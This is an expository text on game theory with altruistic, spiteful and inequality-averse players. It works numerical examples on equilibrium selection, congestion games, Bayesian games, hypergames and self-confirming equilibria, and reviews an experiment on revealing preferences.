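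Every entry except the one for two Bens follows from a unique equilibrium. The game between two Bens has two pure equilibria and a mixed one in which each cooperates with probability 1/2. In the mixed equilibrium, the four cells are equally likely, so each Ben averages (4.5 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.625.

### Choosing between equilibria

Two Bens who know each other's weights still can't tell which equilibrium to expect, so the analyst needs a further rule. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined the two best-known rules. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it is at least as good for every player as any other equilibrium, and better for someone. For the Bens, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is mutual cooperation, so the entry in the table becomes 4.5.

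The other rule, *risk dominance*, favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure of each other. For each equilibrium, the analyst works out how much each player would lose by being the only one to leave it, and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Each Ben would lose 0.25 by leaving either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so the two equilibria tie. Under this rule, they would cooperate if both had a weight of 0.16 and defect if both had a weight of 0.14.

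When two conditional cooperators have different weights, mutual cooperation is risk-dominant if the average of their weights is above the midpoint between the thresholds δ_C and δ_D. In this game, that midpoint is 0.15. A player with a weight of 0.12 would therefore defect against someone with the same weight but cooperate with someone whose weight is 0.19.

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance is obviously the right rule for choosing between equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten at first gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later preferred risk dominance. In some models of large populations where players usually choose best replies but occasionally switch strategies at random, the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in the long run. If players instead copy those who do well, the payoff-dominant equilibrium can prevail.

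The mixed equilibrium is a weak prediction for the Bens, because a Ben who thinks the other is even slightly more likely to cooperate than defect should always cooperate. Its value of 2.625 is still a reasonable entry, since neither pure equilibrium is safer at exactly 0.15 and two Bens who guessed would earn the same on average.

Suppose each player is equally likely to meet an Ann, a Ben or a Cat. Ann then averages 2.33 and Cat averages 3, while Ben's average depends on which equilibrium two Bens play when they meet. He comes first with 3.33 if they both cooperate, second with 2.71 if they play the mixed equilibrium, and last with 2.17 if they both defect. Any claim that conditional cooperators do well or badly against other types therefore depends partly on how they play among themselves.

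### A dilemma with no pure equilibrium

A symmetric game with two strategies always has at least one pure equilibrium when both players have linear weights. If either player has a dominant strategy, that strategy and the other player's best reply to it form an equilibrium. If neither does, both players are conditional cooperators or both are conditional defectors, since no game has both types. Two conditional cooperators are in equilibrium when they make the same choice, and two conditional defectors are in equilibrium when they make different choices.

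Players with different kinds of valuation have no such guarantee. Suppose Dan and Eve play a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Dan dislikes inequality as Fehr and Schmidt describe, with α = 0.5 for being behind and β = 0.6 for being ahead. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2 to him, and cooperating with a defector is worth −0.5 × 5 = −2.5. Eve is a linear altruist with δ = 0.3, so the same outcomes are worth 3.5 and 1.5 to her.

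| | Eve: C | Eve: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Dan: C** | **3**, 3 | −2.5, **3.5** |
| **Dan: D** | 2, **1.5** | **1**, 1 |

Dan wants to match Eve's choice, while Eve wants to choose differently from him. If both cooperate, Eve would rather defect. If she defects, Dan would rather defect too. Eve would then rather cooperate, and so would Dan once she did, which brings them back to the start. No cell has two bold numbers, although the objective game is symmetric and has a dominant strategy.

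The only equilibrium is mixed. Suppose Dan cooperates with probability p. Eve expects 3p + 1.5(1 − p) from cooperating and 3.5p + (1 − p) from defecting, and these are equal when p = 1/2. Suppose Eve cooperates with probability q. Dan expects 3q − 2.5(1 − q) from cooperating and 2q + (1 − q) from defecting, and these are equal when q = 7/9.

To convert this into objective payoffs, the analyst weights the payoffs in each cell by its probability. Both cooperate with probability 7/18, Dan alone cooperates with probability 2/18, Eve alone with probability 7/18, and neither with probability 2/18. Dan therefore earns (7 × 3 + 2 × 0 + 7 × 5 + 2 × 1)/18 ≈ 3.22, and Eve earns (7 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 7 × 0 + 2 × 1)/18 ≈ 1.83. Both do better than the 1 that two selfish players would get. Dan does much better than Eve, even though he is the one who dislikes unequal shares. His subjective payoff is only 1.78,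 because most of his advantage comes from unequal outcomes.

### Why each player's mix depends on the other's table

As in any mixed equilibrium, Dan cooperates with the probability that makes Eve indifferent between her options. His probability therefore depends on Eve's payoffs rather than his own, and hers depends on his payoffs.

Tuyls and colleagues turn this into a general method for splitting an asymmetric game into two symmetric ones. Their theorem applies when both players have the same number of strategies. In an equilibrium where both players use every strategy with positive probability, each plays the mix that two copies of the opponent would play against each other. The reverse also holds, so an analyst can solve the two symmetric games and combine the answers.

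Two Eves would face a Snowdrift game and cooperate half the time in its mixed equilibrium. Two Dans would face a Stag Hunt, and in its mixed equilibrium they would cooperate seven times in nine. When Dan meets Eve, the probabilities are swapped, so Dan cooperates half the time and Eve seven times in nine.

Tuyls and colleagues use the Battle of the Sexes as one of their examples. Each player gets 3 for a shared evening at his or her favourite entertainment, 2 for a shared evening at the other's favourite, and nothing if they go to different places. Two film lovers would each have to choose the opera three times in five to keep the other indifferent between the opera and the film. An opera lover facing a film lover chooses the opera equally often, for the same reason. His payoffs determine this frequency, even though it also fits her taste for opera.

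A second theorem extends the method to equilibria in which the players use only some of their strategies, provided they use the same ones. For a pure equilibrium, this means that both cooperate or both defect. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for Ben and Cat because it is one for two Bens and also for two Cats. It is not one for Ben and Ann, because two Anns would not cooperate. When the players make different choices, as Ann and Cat do, the analyst must first relabel one player's strategies. (The proof of this theorem swaps the two players' tables at one point, but the theorem itself is correct.)

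The method saves little work in a game with two strategies. It is mainly useful in larger games, where two separate symmetric games are much easier to draw and examine than one game in which each player's behaviour depends on the other's.

### Changing the opponent's behaviour

When opponents know a player's valuation, a change in it can change what they do. Salahshour and Couzin base their account of how cooperation evolves on this effect. If Ann's weight rose from 0.05 to 0.25 and Ben could see it, he would start cooperating with her, and her objective payoff against him would rise from 1 to 4.5. If Ben could not see the change, he would keep defecting, and her payoff would fall to 0. Even when the change is visible, it lowers her payoff by 0.5 against Cat, who cooperates either way, and by 1 against a player with Ann's old weight.

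In a mixed equilibrium, a change in one player's valuation can change the other player's behaviour instead of their own. Suppose Dan comes to hate being behind twice as much, so that α rises from 0.5 to 1. He still cooperates half the time, because Eve's table has not changed. Eve now has to cooperate with probability 6/7 instead of 7/9 to keep him indifferent, which raises his earnings from 3.22 to 3.5.

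Eve can gain in a similar way by becoming more altruistic. If δ rises from 0.3 to 0.35, she cooperates as often as before, but Dan now cooperates three times in four, and her earnings rise from 1.83 to 2.64. These predictions are demanding because each player must choose the exact probabilities that keep the other indifferent. The response of a conditional cooperator like Ben is easier to believe, because he strictly prefers the action he takes. Whether such advantages make a valuation spread through a population is a separate question.

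### When more altruism makes both players worse off

Caring about others can improve an opponent's behaviour, but two players who care more do not always do better, even when they care equally. The plainest exception is a player who cares more about the other than about herself. Suppose that helping lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 1. Selfish players do not help and get 0, while two players who each place a weight above 2/3 on the other's payoff help each other and get −1 each.

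Weights below 1/2 can also do harm. Milchtaich (2012) shows in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* that when everyone's weight rises gradually and by the same amount, the effect on objective payoffs depends on whether the equilibrium is stable. At a stable equilibrium, where small changes in behaviour create incentives to reverse them, more altruism raises payoffs or leaves them unchanged. At an equilibrium where small changes reinforce themselves, more altruism lowers payoffs if it changes behaviour.

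The mixed equilibria of the two Prisoner's Dilemmas used so far show both effects. Each row describes two players with the same weight.

| Objective game | Weight of both players | Chance that each cooperates | Objective payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 4.5 | 0.12 | 80% | 3.72 |
| R = 4.5 | 0.15 | 50% | 2.63 |
| R = 4.5 | 0.18 | 20% | 1.62 |
| R = 3 | 0.25 | 25% | 1.69 |
| R = 3 | 0.30 | 50% | 2.25 |
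| R = 3 | 0.35 | 75% | 2.69 |

When R = 4.5, the players are conditional cooperators. The more altruistic they are, the less confident they need to be that the other will cooperate, so a lower chance of cooperation leaves them indifferent. This equilibrium is unstable, so people are unlikely to stay in it for long. When R = 3, the players are conditional defectors. If one starts cooperating more often, the other wants to cooperate less, which makes the equilibrium stable.

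When giving weight to each other's payoffs makes both players worse off, an analyst cannot always avoid that result by choosing a different equilibrium. Milchtaich gives a variant of rock–paper–scissors with only one equilibrium, which is unstable. In Hashidate's notation, where a player's own payoff has a weight of 1, raising the weight on the other's payoff from 0 to 0.25 slightly lowers each player's objective payoff, from −0.411 to −0.422.

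### Altruists who cannot punish

In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue that when people deal with each other more than once, altruists are easy to exploit and find it hard to punish a betrayal. An altruist may even do something undesirable to discourage others from exploiting her later. People may also save too little for old age because they know a relative will help them, and everyone might be better off if the relative could promise not to.

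In *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, Alger and Weibull (2017) examine punishment in an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their players use *grim trigger*, a strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. In one example the payoffs are T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, double those in the game with R = 3.

Selfish players can sustain cooperation in this game if they value a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now. Mild altruism lowers this threshold by making defection less tempting. At an altruism weight of 0.2, the threshold is a third. Between 0.2 and 0.4, grim trigger doesn't work, no matter how patient the players are. Once the weight reaches 0.4, they would cooperate even in a single round.

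The players in this gap are conditional defectors. Each would rather cooperate with a defector than defect too, so neither would carry out the threat to defect forever. Conditional cooperators, such as two Bens in the game with R = 4.5, would carry it out.

Alger and Weibull restrict their analysis to grim trigger, but a different punishment would sustain cooperation here. Suppose that whoever defects first must cooperate in every later round while the other player defects. With R = 3 and weights of 0.3, both players would carry this out, because each one's action is a best reply to the other's. Defecting would gain a player 0.5 once and then leave her with a subjective payoff of 1.5 in every round instead of 3. The punishment therefore deters defection if the next round counts for at least a quarter as much as the present one, which is less patience than selfish players need. Altruism prevents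 cooperation here only if the players cannot agree on this unusual punishment.

Bernheim and Stark's own example, which Alger and Weibull reconstruct, is about sharing. Two people each choose how much to take, x and y, up to a maximum of 0.99, and the first gets an objective payoff of [x(1 − y)]^(1/4). If they cooperate, both take 1/2 and get 0.71. Without cooperation, selfish people take the maximum and get 0.32 each, while people with a weight of 0.1 take 0.9 and get 0.55. Here too the only punishment is a return to the one-round equilibrium, so altruists lose less when cooperation breaks down. To sustain cooperation, they must therefore place more value on the next round relative to the present one. The minimum rises from 0.25 for selfish people to 0.33 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.39 at a weight of 1/3. (Alger and Weibull put the first increase at 40 per cent, but their formula gives about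 33.)

### Altruists who cannot leave a bad convention

Altruism can also fail to get people out of a bad equilibrium. Suppose two people both get a if they follow convention A, both get the smaller amount b if they follow convention B, and get nothing if they choose differently. If both follow B, one person switching to A alone would reduce both payoffs to zero, so even a complete altruist stays with B. Alger and Weibull prove the same for any number of players.

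A homo moralis, who asks what would happen if others did the same, will leave B if her degree of morality κ is above b/a. When everyone shares this valuation, the bad equilibrium in which all play B disappears. But a single moral player in a large selfish group may harm the others by playing A alone, because each of them loses b by failing to coordinate with her. An altruist would have played B with them.

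### Larger groups with unequal altruism

In a *congestion game*, many players each choose a route or some other shared resource, and the delay on it depends on how many others choose the same one. A pure equilibrium always exists when all the players are selfish, but may not exist when some are selfish and others are altruistic.

Hoefer and Skopalik (2008), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, give an example with three selfish drivers, one altruist and two identical roads. A driver's delay is 4 if she is alone on her road, 8 if two share it, 9 if three do and 11 if all four do. The altruist wants to minimise the total delay of all four drivers.

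If the drivers split evenly, their total delay is 4 × 8 = 32. The altruist then switches roads, because a three-to-one split lowers the total to 3 × 9 + 4 = 31. A selfish driver on the busy road can then cut his own delay from 9 to 8 by moving to the quiet one, which restores the even split. Whenever three or four drivers share a road, at least one of them is selfish and wants to leave, so no arrangement lasts. As with Dan and Eve, there is no pure equilibrium only because the players value the game differently. Four selfish drivers would settle on the even split, and four altruists would settle on the three-to-one split.

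The problem arises here because the third driver adds so little to the delay. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that if every delay rises linearly with the number of users, a pure equilibrium exists for any combination of weights, and players who keep switching to better routes will eventually reach one. If delays rise as the square of the number of users, some road networks have no pure equilibrium. Deciding whether a given network has one is then NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case.

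Even when equilibria exist, altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, measure this by the *price of anarchy*, the total objective cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Each player minimises (1 − a) × own cost + a × total cost, where a ranges from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for someone who counts everyone's cost equally.

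In congestion games with linear delays, the price of anarchy is 2.5 if everyone is selfish and 3 if everyone is an altruist with a = 1. Altruists are reluctant to make a move that would hurt others, even when a series of such moves would lead to a better outcome, so more arrangements can become equilibria.

Sharing the cost of a facility gives a starker example. Suppose ten people each pay 2 towards a facility that costs 20, although another that costs 1 would serve them all. A selfish person would leave and pay 1 alone. Someone with a = 1/2 is indifferent between leaving and staying, because leaving would raise the group's total cost from 20 to 21. A group of such people can therefore remain in an equilibrium that costs 20 times as much as necessary, whereas the worst possible ratio for ten selfish people is 10.

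These are worst cases, and altruism often improves the best equilibria. In both kinds of game, Chen and colleagues' upper limit on the cost of the best equilibrium falls as everyone becomes more altruistic. The worst case also improves if each player picks just one resource from the same list and delays rise linearly. For groups with unequal altruism in more general congestion games, their upper limit on the price of anarchy depends on both the highest and the lowest a. It is 3 if everyone has a = 1, but 7 if the values range from 0 to 1. They do not show that the ratio gets that high, so unequal altruism may be less harmful than this limit allows.

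Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, finds an exact limit for a different model, in which each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. Brown is interested in self-driving cars that account for the delay they cause. His worst case needs only three roads. The first always takes 2 hours, the second takes 2x hours, where x is its share of all traffic, and the third always takes 1 hour. Half the drivers are selfish and can use any road, while the other half cannot use the third.

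If everyone is selfish, half the traffic takes the second road, half takes the third, and every trip lasts an hour. Suppose instead that the drivers who cannot use the third road are altruists. With half the traffic on the second road, an altruist there counts her own hour plus another hour of delay that she causes others. The first road, which takes 2 hours, looks no worse to her, so the altruists may move to it. Selfish drivers then move from the third road to the second, although the third was just as quick, and the average trip rises to an hour and a half. The example relies on ties, but making the first road slightly faster and the third slightly slower removes them and leaves almost the same loss.

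Brown proves that when delays increase linearly with traffic on this kind of road network, altruists can raise the total delay to at most 1.5 times what it would be if all drivers were selfish. The possible harm is greatest when half the drivers are altruists, and it falls to zero as the population becomes entirely selfish or entirely altruistic.

The harm in his example depends on the altruists being unable to use the third road. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, study networks made by joining roads end to end or side by side. They prove that adding altruists never increases total delay if every driver can use every route from start to finish.

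## Solving the game when valuations are hidden or misread

So far, Ann, Ben and Cat have known one another's weights, but people often don't. *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?* (Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau, 2017) reports that in an experiment by the economist Paul Healy, both players correctly predicted how the other ranked the outcomes in only 64 per cent of games.

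Only Ben needs this knowledge, since Ann and Cat have dominant strategies. How an analyst should solve Ben's games depends on how Ben predicts an opponent's choice.

### Hidden types with known frequencies

Suppose Ben cannot tell his opponents apart but knows how common each type is. John Harsanyi showed in 1967–68 how to analyse such a game. A chance move picks each player's type, each player learns only her own, and everyone knows the probabilities. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every type does as well as it can on average, given what the other types do. If a player of type θ meets type θ′ with probability π(θ′|θ), and type θ′ plays s(θ′), her expected subjective payoff from action x is

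Σ π(θ′|θ) × u_θ(x, s(θ′))

where the sum runs over the opponent's possible types. In equilibrium, s(θ) is an action that makes this sum as large as possible.

In the game with T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0, Ben cooperates, as before, if he expects at least half of his opponents to do so. If all Bens cooperate, the cooperators are the Bens and the Cats, so this is an equilibrium when Bens and Cats make up at least half of the population. If all Bens defect, only the Cats cooperate, so this is an equilibrium when Cats make up at most half. Many populations meet both conditions. For example, if each type makes up a third of the population, a Ben expects two thirds of his opponents to cooperate in the first equilibrium and one third in the second.

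The table gives average objective payoffs in that population. The last column repeats the case where players know one another's types and two Bens cooperate.

| | Hidden types, Bens cooperate | Hidden types, Bens defect | Known types |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 3.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| **Ben** | 3 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| **Cat** | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

If the Bens cooperate, hiding the types helps Ann because they can no longer single her out. If the Bens defect, Cat loses the most because they now exploit her too.

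There are two equilibria partly because all the Bens are alike. Suppose instead that the middle third of the population has weights spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2. The confidence these players need before they cooperate then falls evenly from 100 per cent to zero as their weights rise. If a share q of the whole population cooperates, a share q of the middle group has enough confidence to cooperate. The Cats, who are another third of the population, also cooperate, so q = 1/3 + q/3, which gives q = 1/2. This is the only equilibrium, with people whose weights are above 0.15 cooperating and the rest defecting.

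Players often have some clue about an opponent. *Games with Perception* (Iñarra, Laruelle and Zuazo-Garin, 2015) studies players who perceive their opponent as one of two kinds but do not know how the opponent perceives them. In the model, this perception does not affect payoffs, and whether players can treat the two kinds differently in equilibrium depends on the perceived characteristic and the game.

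A clue about types gives Ben a better reason to discriminate. Suppose that Cats look kind to others 80 per cent of the time, Bens 50 per cent and Anns 20 per cent, and that each type again makes up a third of the players. If every Ben cooperates only with people who look kind, then 70 per cent of kind-looking opponents cooperate with him and 30 per cent of unkind-looking ones do, so he is right to discriminate. The two earlier equilibria disappear. Even if all other Bens cooperated with everyone, only 47 per cent of unkind-looking opponents would cooperate. If all other Bens defected, the 53 per cent of kind-looking opponents who are Cats would still cooperate.

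All this assumes that Ben knows his own subjective payoffs. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* uses the term *private values* for games in which a player's payoffs depend on her own type and everyone's actions, but not on the opponent's type. Fixed weights satisfy this condition, but Levine's rule violates it because it makes Ben care less about a spiteful opponent. With the coefficients used earlier (−0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, and λ = 0.5), cooperating lowers his subjective payoff by 1 if the stranger is a defecting Ann, and raises it by 0.4 with a cooperating Ben and 0.85 with a cooperating Cat. If a third of strangers are of each type, cooperating raises his payoff by 0.08 on average, so he cooperates.

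### Each player in a different game

A Bayesian player may face an unlikely opponent, but he has the right odds. But Ben could also be sure who his opponent is and be wrong. Bennett proposed *hypergames* in 1977 to describe such situations (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025, *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*). A hypergame is a list of games, one for each player. Each game contains that player's view of who is playing, what everyone can do and how everyone ranks the outcomes. An effective game between two people has two payoff tables, while a hypergame has four, because each player has one table for herself and another for what she thinks the opponent wants.

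Suppose Ben wrongly assumes that Ann values the outcomes as he does. He solves the game as if both players had his payoffs, chooses the payoff-dominant equilibrium and cooperates. Ann defects, as she would against anyone, so she gets 5 and he gets 0.

Ben would have defected if he had known what Ann was going to do, so the result is not a Nash equilibrium of either player's game. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) would call it a *weak* hypergame equilibrium, in which each player's choice is part of some equilibrium of that player's own game. In a *strong* one, the pair of choices is an equilibrium of every player's game.

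The best-known example of a weak equilibrium is Bennett and Dando's 1979 analysis of the fall of France, which Trencsenyi reconstructs. The French command thought Germany could attack either the Maginot Line or the north. Of these two options, attacking the north was better for Germany whatever France did, so France's best reply was to send its reinforcements there. But the French had left out a third option, an attack through the Ardennes. With the French forces in the north, this gave Germany its best outcome and France its worst.

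The next table shows Ben's objective payoff when he is right or wrong about his opponent, and whether the opponent does what he expected. In the middle column, the opponent is a Ben who believes the same thing about him. We assume that two players cooperate if each takes the other for a Ben.

| Ben takes the opponent for | Really Ann | Really a Ben | Really Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 1, as expected | 1, as expected | 5, surprise |
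| **a Ben** | 0, surprise | 4.5, as expected | 4.5, as expected |
| **Cat** | 0, surprise | 4.5, as expected | 4.5, as expected |

Some mistakes, such as taking Cat for a Ben, do not reduce payoffs. Of the mistakes that cause no surprise, the most harmful occurs when two Bens take each other for Anns. They get 1 each and could have had 4.5. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) makes the general point that if all players do what the others expect, they have no reason to revise their views, even if those views are wrong.

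A surprise may not lead Ben to the truth either. If he assumed that Ann shared his payoffs and she defected, he could conclude that she does share them but expected *him* to defect. If he then defects in the next round, they reach mutual defection, which is an equilibrium of both players' games, and he can go on thinking that she would cooperate if she trusted him.

The games so far are *first-level* hypergames, in which no player suspects that the others might see a different game. In a *second-level* hypergame, at least one player knows that the others may see the game differently. Suppose one Ben takes another for an Ann, and the second Ben knows this. The second Ben expects the first to defect, so he defects too, even though he knows that they are both Bens. For them to cooperate, he would have to correct the first Ben's mistake.

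Working backwards from behaviour to beliefs is much harder. Trencsenyi wrote a program that searches for hypergames in which a given outcome makes sense. For mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, he allowed players to be selfish, devoted to the other player, hostile or cooperative, and to expect any of these attitudes in their opponent. The program found four games in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Each player might see any of the four, so there are 16 possible pairs. An analyst who sees two people cooperate once cannot tell which pair is correct.

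### Disagreeing about the odds

Players may also know that types are hidden but be wrong about how common each type is. Harsanyi's method allows players to hold different probabilities, provided everyone knows what they are. Teneketzis and Castanon (1987), in *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*, drop this condition. Their players disagree about the odds, and each wrongly assumes that the other agrees. For example, one Ben might cooperate because he thinks that 60 per cent of people are Cats, while another defects because he thinks that 60 per cent are Anns. Each would expect the other to make the same choice as himself.

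Teneketzis and Castanon use two games, one of which chance selects. The payoffs below are one set that meets their conditions.

| Game 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 7, 7 | 5, 4 |
| **Down** | 4, 5 | 0, 0 |

| Game 2 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 4 | 0, 7 |
| **Down** | 7, 0 | 5, 5 |

Up and Left are dominant in game 1, and Down and Right are dominant in game 2. The games are equally likely, but the row player thinks the chance of game 1 is 60 per cent and the column player thinks it is 40 per cent. If neither learns which game they are in, the row player chooses Up and expects Left, while the column player chooses Right and expects Down. Over many games, the row player would average a payoff of 2.5 and the column player 5.5. Each sees the opposite of what he expected, so both realise at once that they disagree.

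If the column player learns which game it is, and both know he has learned it, he chooses Left in game 1 and Right in game 2. The row player still thinks game 1 is more likely, but now prefers Down, which he values at 4.4 against 4.2 for Up. The column player's average falls to 5 and the row player's rises to 4.5, so the information hurts the player who has it and helps the other. Teneketzis and Castanon point out that this never happens in these symmetric games when players agree on the odds.

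Both players misjudge the effect of the information. The column player expects it, by his own estimate of the odds, to raise his average payoff from 3 to 5, and the row player expects it to lower his own from 5.8 to 4.4. Neither will discover his mistake from the other's behaviour, because each now sees the choices he expects.

### How much a mistake costs

*Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game* (Zwillinger and San Clemente, 2023) measures how much a player loses by slightly misreading an opponent's preferences. It covers all 78 different two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. One player may have two neighbouring ranks in the opponent's ranking swapped, and the opponent knows what this player believes and takes advantage of it. The mistake makes no difference in 44 of the games. In the other 34, the mistaken player loses an average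 of 1.87 points, which is a large loss when payoffs run only from 1 to 4.

The loss falls to 0.96 if the player knows she may have made such a mistake and guards against the worst case, and the opponent knows she is doing so. (Zwillinger and San Clemente's own averages show that the extra uncertainty makes her better off, although they conclude the opposite.) Someone like Ben may therefore gain more from admitting that he could be wrong about an opponent than from refining his best guess.

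With more than two players, some may understand more of the situation than others. *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity* (Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo, 2025) models people who bet on the next result of a random process after seeing records of different lengths. Those with the shortest record assume that everyone has the same one. The analyst solves their game first, then works out what the player with the next-shortest record will do given their choices, and so on up to the best informed. Each player's strategy is part of an equilibrium of the game as she sees it, but the strategies together need not be an equilibrium of any single game. If two well-informed players compete hard enough, the best informed can lose money while the least informed make some.

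The same procedure works for misread valuations if each player understands the players below her. When two players misread each other in different ways, the procedure has no obvious starting point, so the analyst has to solve each player's game separately.

### Mistakes that survive experience

Players who meet often may not need to find out what game they are in. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who know their own payoffs and start with beliefs about one another's strategies in an infinitely repeated game. If those beliefs are compatible with the true strategies, which roughly means that nobody has ruled out what actually happens, the players learn to predict one another's behaviour accurately without having to learn what the others want.

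Players can correctly predict how a game will be played while holding false beliefs about each other. *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1991) defines a *subjective equilibrium* as a set of strategies that satisfies two conditions: each player's strategy is a best reply to her own beliefs, and the resulting play is exactly what each player's beliefs predict. Further observation can then only strengthen those beliefs. For example, two Bens who take each other for Anns are in a subjective equilibrium if they defect in every round. Each correctly expects the other to defect but is wrong about how the other would respond to cooperation, and neither finds out because neither cooperates.

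*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a similar idea for games with several moves. Players' beliefs must be correct about everything that happens in equilibrium but may be wrong about situations that never arise. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* applies this idea to players who begin with no information about their opponents' payoffs and see only how those opponents act. These players never get evidence against their mistaken forecasts of what would happen in situations that don't arise.

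Kalai and Lehrer prove that if players can see all of one another's actions, they behave in a subjective equilibrium much as they would in some Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium can still be bad for both players. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium even for two Bens who know each other perfectly well, so the theorem does not rule out their getting 1 each for ever.

Whether the mistake lasts depends on how much payoff a player gives up to test it. If one Ben cooperates once while the other defects, his subjective payoff falls from 1 to 0.75. If this persuades the other to cooperate from then on, the first Ben gains 3.5 in every later round. With ten rounds left after the test, it is worthwhile if he thinks it has more than about a 0.7 per cent chance of working. The Bens' mistake should therefore last only if they are almost certain they are right, care little about the future or seldom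 meet the same person twice.

Testing does not help much among strangers. In the population with a third of each type, suppose all Bens defect. Each Ben correctly sees that a third of people cooperate, but may conclude that all the defectors are Anns. Even if one Ben learned that half of the defectors were Bens, he would still defect, because two thirds of his opponents would. The Bens can reach the better equilibrium only if enough of them change their expectations together.

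Players can also be wrong about their own payoffs. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Subjective Games and Equilibria*, extend their approach to players who do not know the game itself. One of their examples is the *bandit problem*, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who has bad luck on the best machine may stop playing it and so never learn that it is the best.

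Matsushima (1998), in *Towards a Theory of Subjective Games*, describes a case where learning leads players to misread the game. Individuals meet random opponents in a symmetric game without knowing the objective payoffs, and in each period they form a new subjective payoff function from what they have learned. In the long run, they wrongly believe that they have no conflict of interest with their opponents. They see one outcome as best for everyone and the action that leads to it as strictly dominant, so they play that action.

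Matsushima's result requires that a player benefit when others choose the same action as she does. A defector in a Prisoner's Dilemma prefers that the other player cooperate, so the condition fails there. The result is more relevant to conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on.

### An experiment that revealed preferences

Brunner and colleagues tested what happens when players learn one another's preferences. At the University of Heidelberg in 2014, 164 people ranked eight pairs of payments, each with an amount for themselves and an amount for someone else. They then played four two-by-two games built from the same pairs, each against a different anonymous opponent and without feedback between games. In these games, 84 players saw only their own ranking of the four outcomes, while the other 80 also saw their opponent's.

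The experimenters used the rankings to write down the effective game for each pair. One game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in money, with €7 each for mutual cooperation and €4 each for mutual defection. If only one player cooperated, the defector got €8 and the cooperator €3. For selfish players, two of the four games have one pure equilibrium, one has two, and one has none. Only 55 per cent of the rankings were consistent with always wanting more money for oneself.

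Brunner and colleagues looked at the 147 decisions, out of 656, where knowing the opponent's preferences should matter most. In these, the opponent had a dominant strategy, and the player had a single equilibrium strategy that was not dominant. Ben is in this position when he meets Ann or Cat. Revealing the opponent's ranking raised the share of equilibrium choices from about 29 to 51 per cent. Among people who never chose a strategy that their own ranking showed to be dominated, the share rose from 24 to 56 per cent. It rose in all four games, but the increase was statistically significant in only one when each was tested separately.

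The increase is large, but the rates are low: without information about their opponents, players chose the equilibrium strategy less often than they would have by tossing a coin. Brunner and colleagues found that players favoured strategies that could lead to their highest-ranked outcome or could not lead to their lowest-ranked one. Once they allowed for this, only the group that saw the opponent's ranking was more likely to choose a strategy if it was the equilibrium one.

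Another reason is that knowing what people want does not guarantee that they will act on it. The game in which information had the clearest effect shows why.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 4 | 8, 3 |
| **Down** | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |

If both players are selfish, the row player should choose Up, so the column player should choose Left. But Right earns the column player more, on average, if the chance of Down is above 20 per cent. Across the four games, people who had a dominated strategy chose it about a quarter of the time. If that rate applied to this game, column players who departed from the equilibrium by choosing Right made more money, on average, than they would have by choosing Left.

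Brunner and colleagues therefore also tried a Bayesian equilibrium that includes a "noisy" type who picks strategies at random. The behaviour of the group without information was consistent with it. They acknowledge that this is weak support, because rankings do not show how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, so the model could fit many patterns of behaviour.

Information also seems to help less in harder games. Brunner and colleagues cite an experiment by Irenaeus Wolff in which three people contributed in turn to a common fund. Showing players how the others would respond to each possible contribution had a much smaller effect on equilibrium play. An analyst who assumes that players know one another's valuations should therefore have evidence that they do, and should expect some of them to depart from equilibrium even then.

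### Telling the cases apart

If both players have dominant strategies, their best choices don't depend on what they know about each other's valuations. Otherwise, the most direct way to find out what they know is to ask each player how they think the opponent ranks the outcomes, then compare the answer with the opponent's own ranking. Healy asked his subjects this just after they had chosen their strategies.

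| What players believe | How to solve the game |
|---|---|
| They are right about this opponent | Nash equilibrium of the effective game |
| They are unsure, but right about how common each type is | Bayesian Nash equilibrium |
| They are wrong about the opponent or the odds, and have little experience | Solve each player's own game, then combine the choices |
| They have long experience, and predict behaviour correctly but may be wrong about the reasons | Subjective or self-confirming equilibrium |

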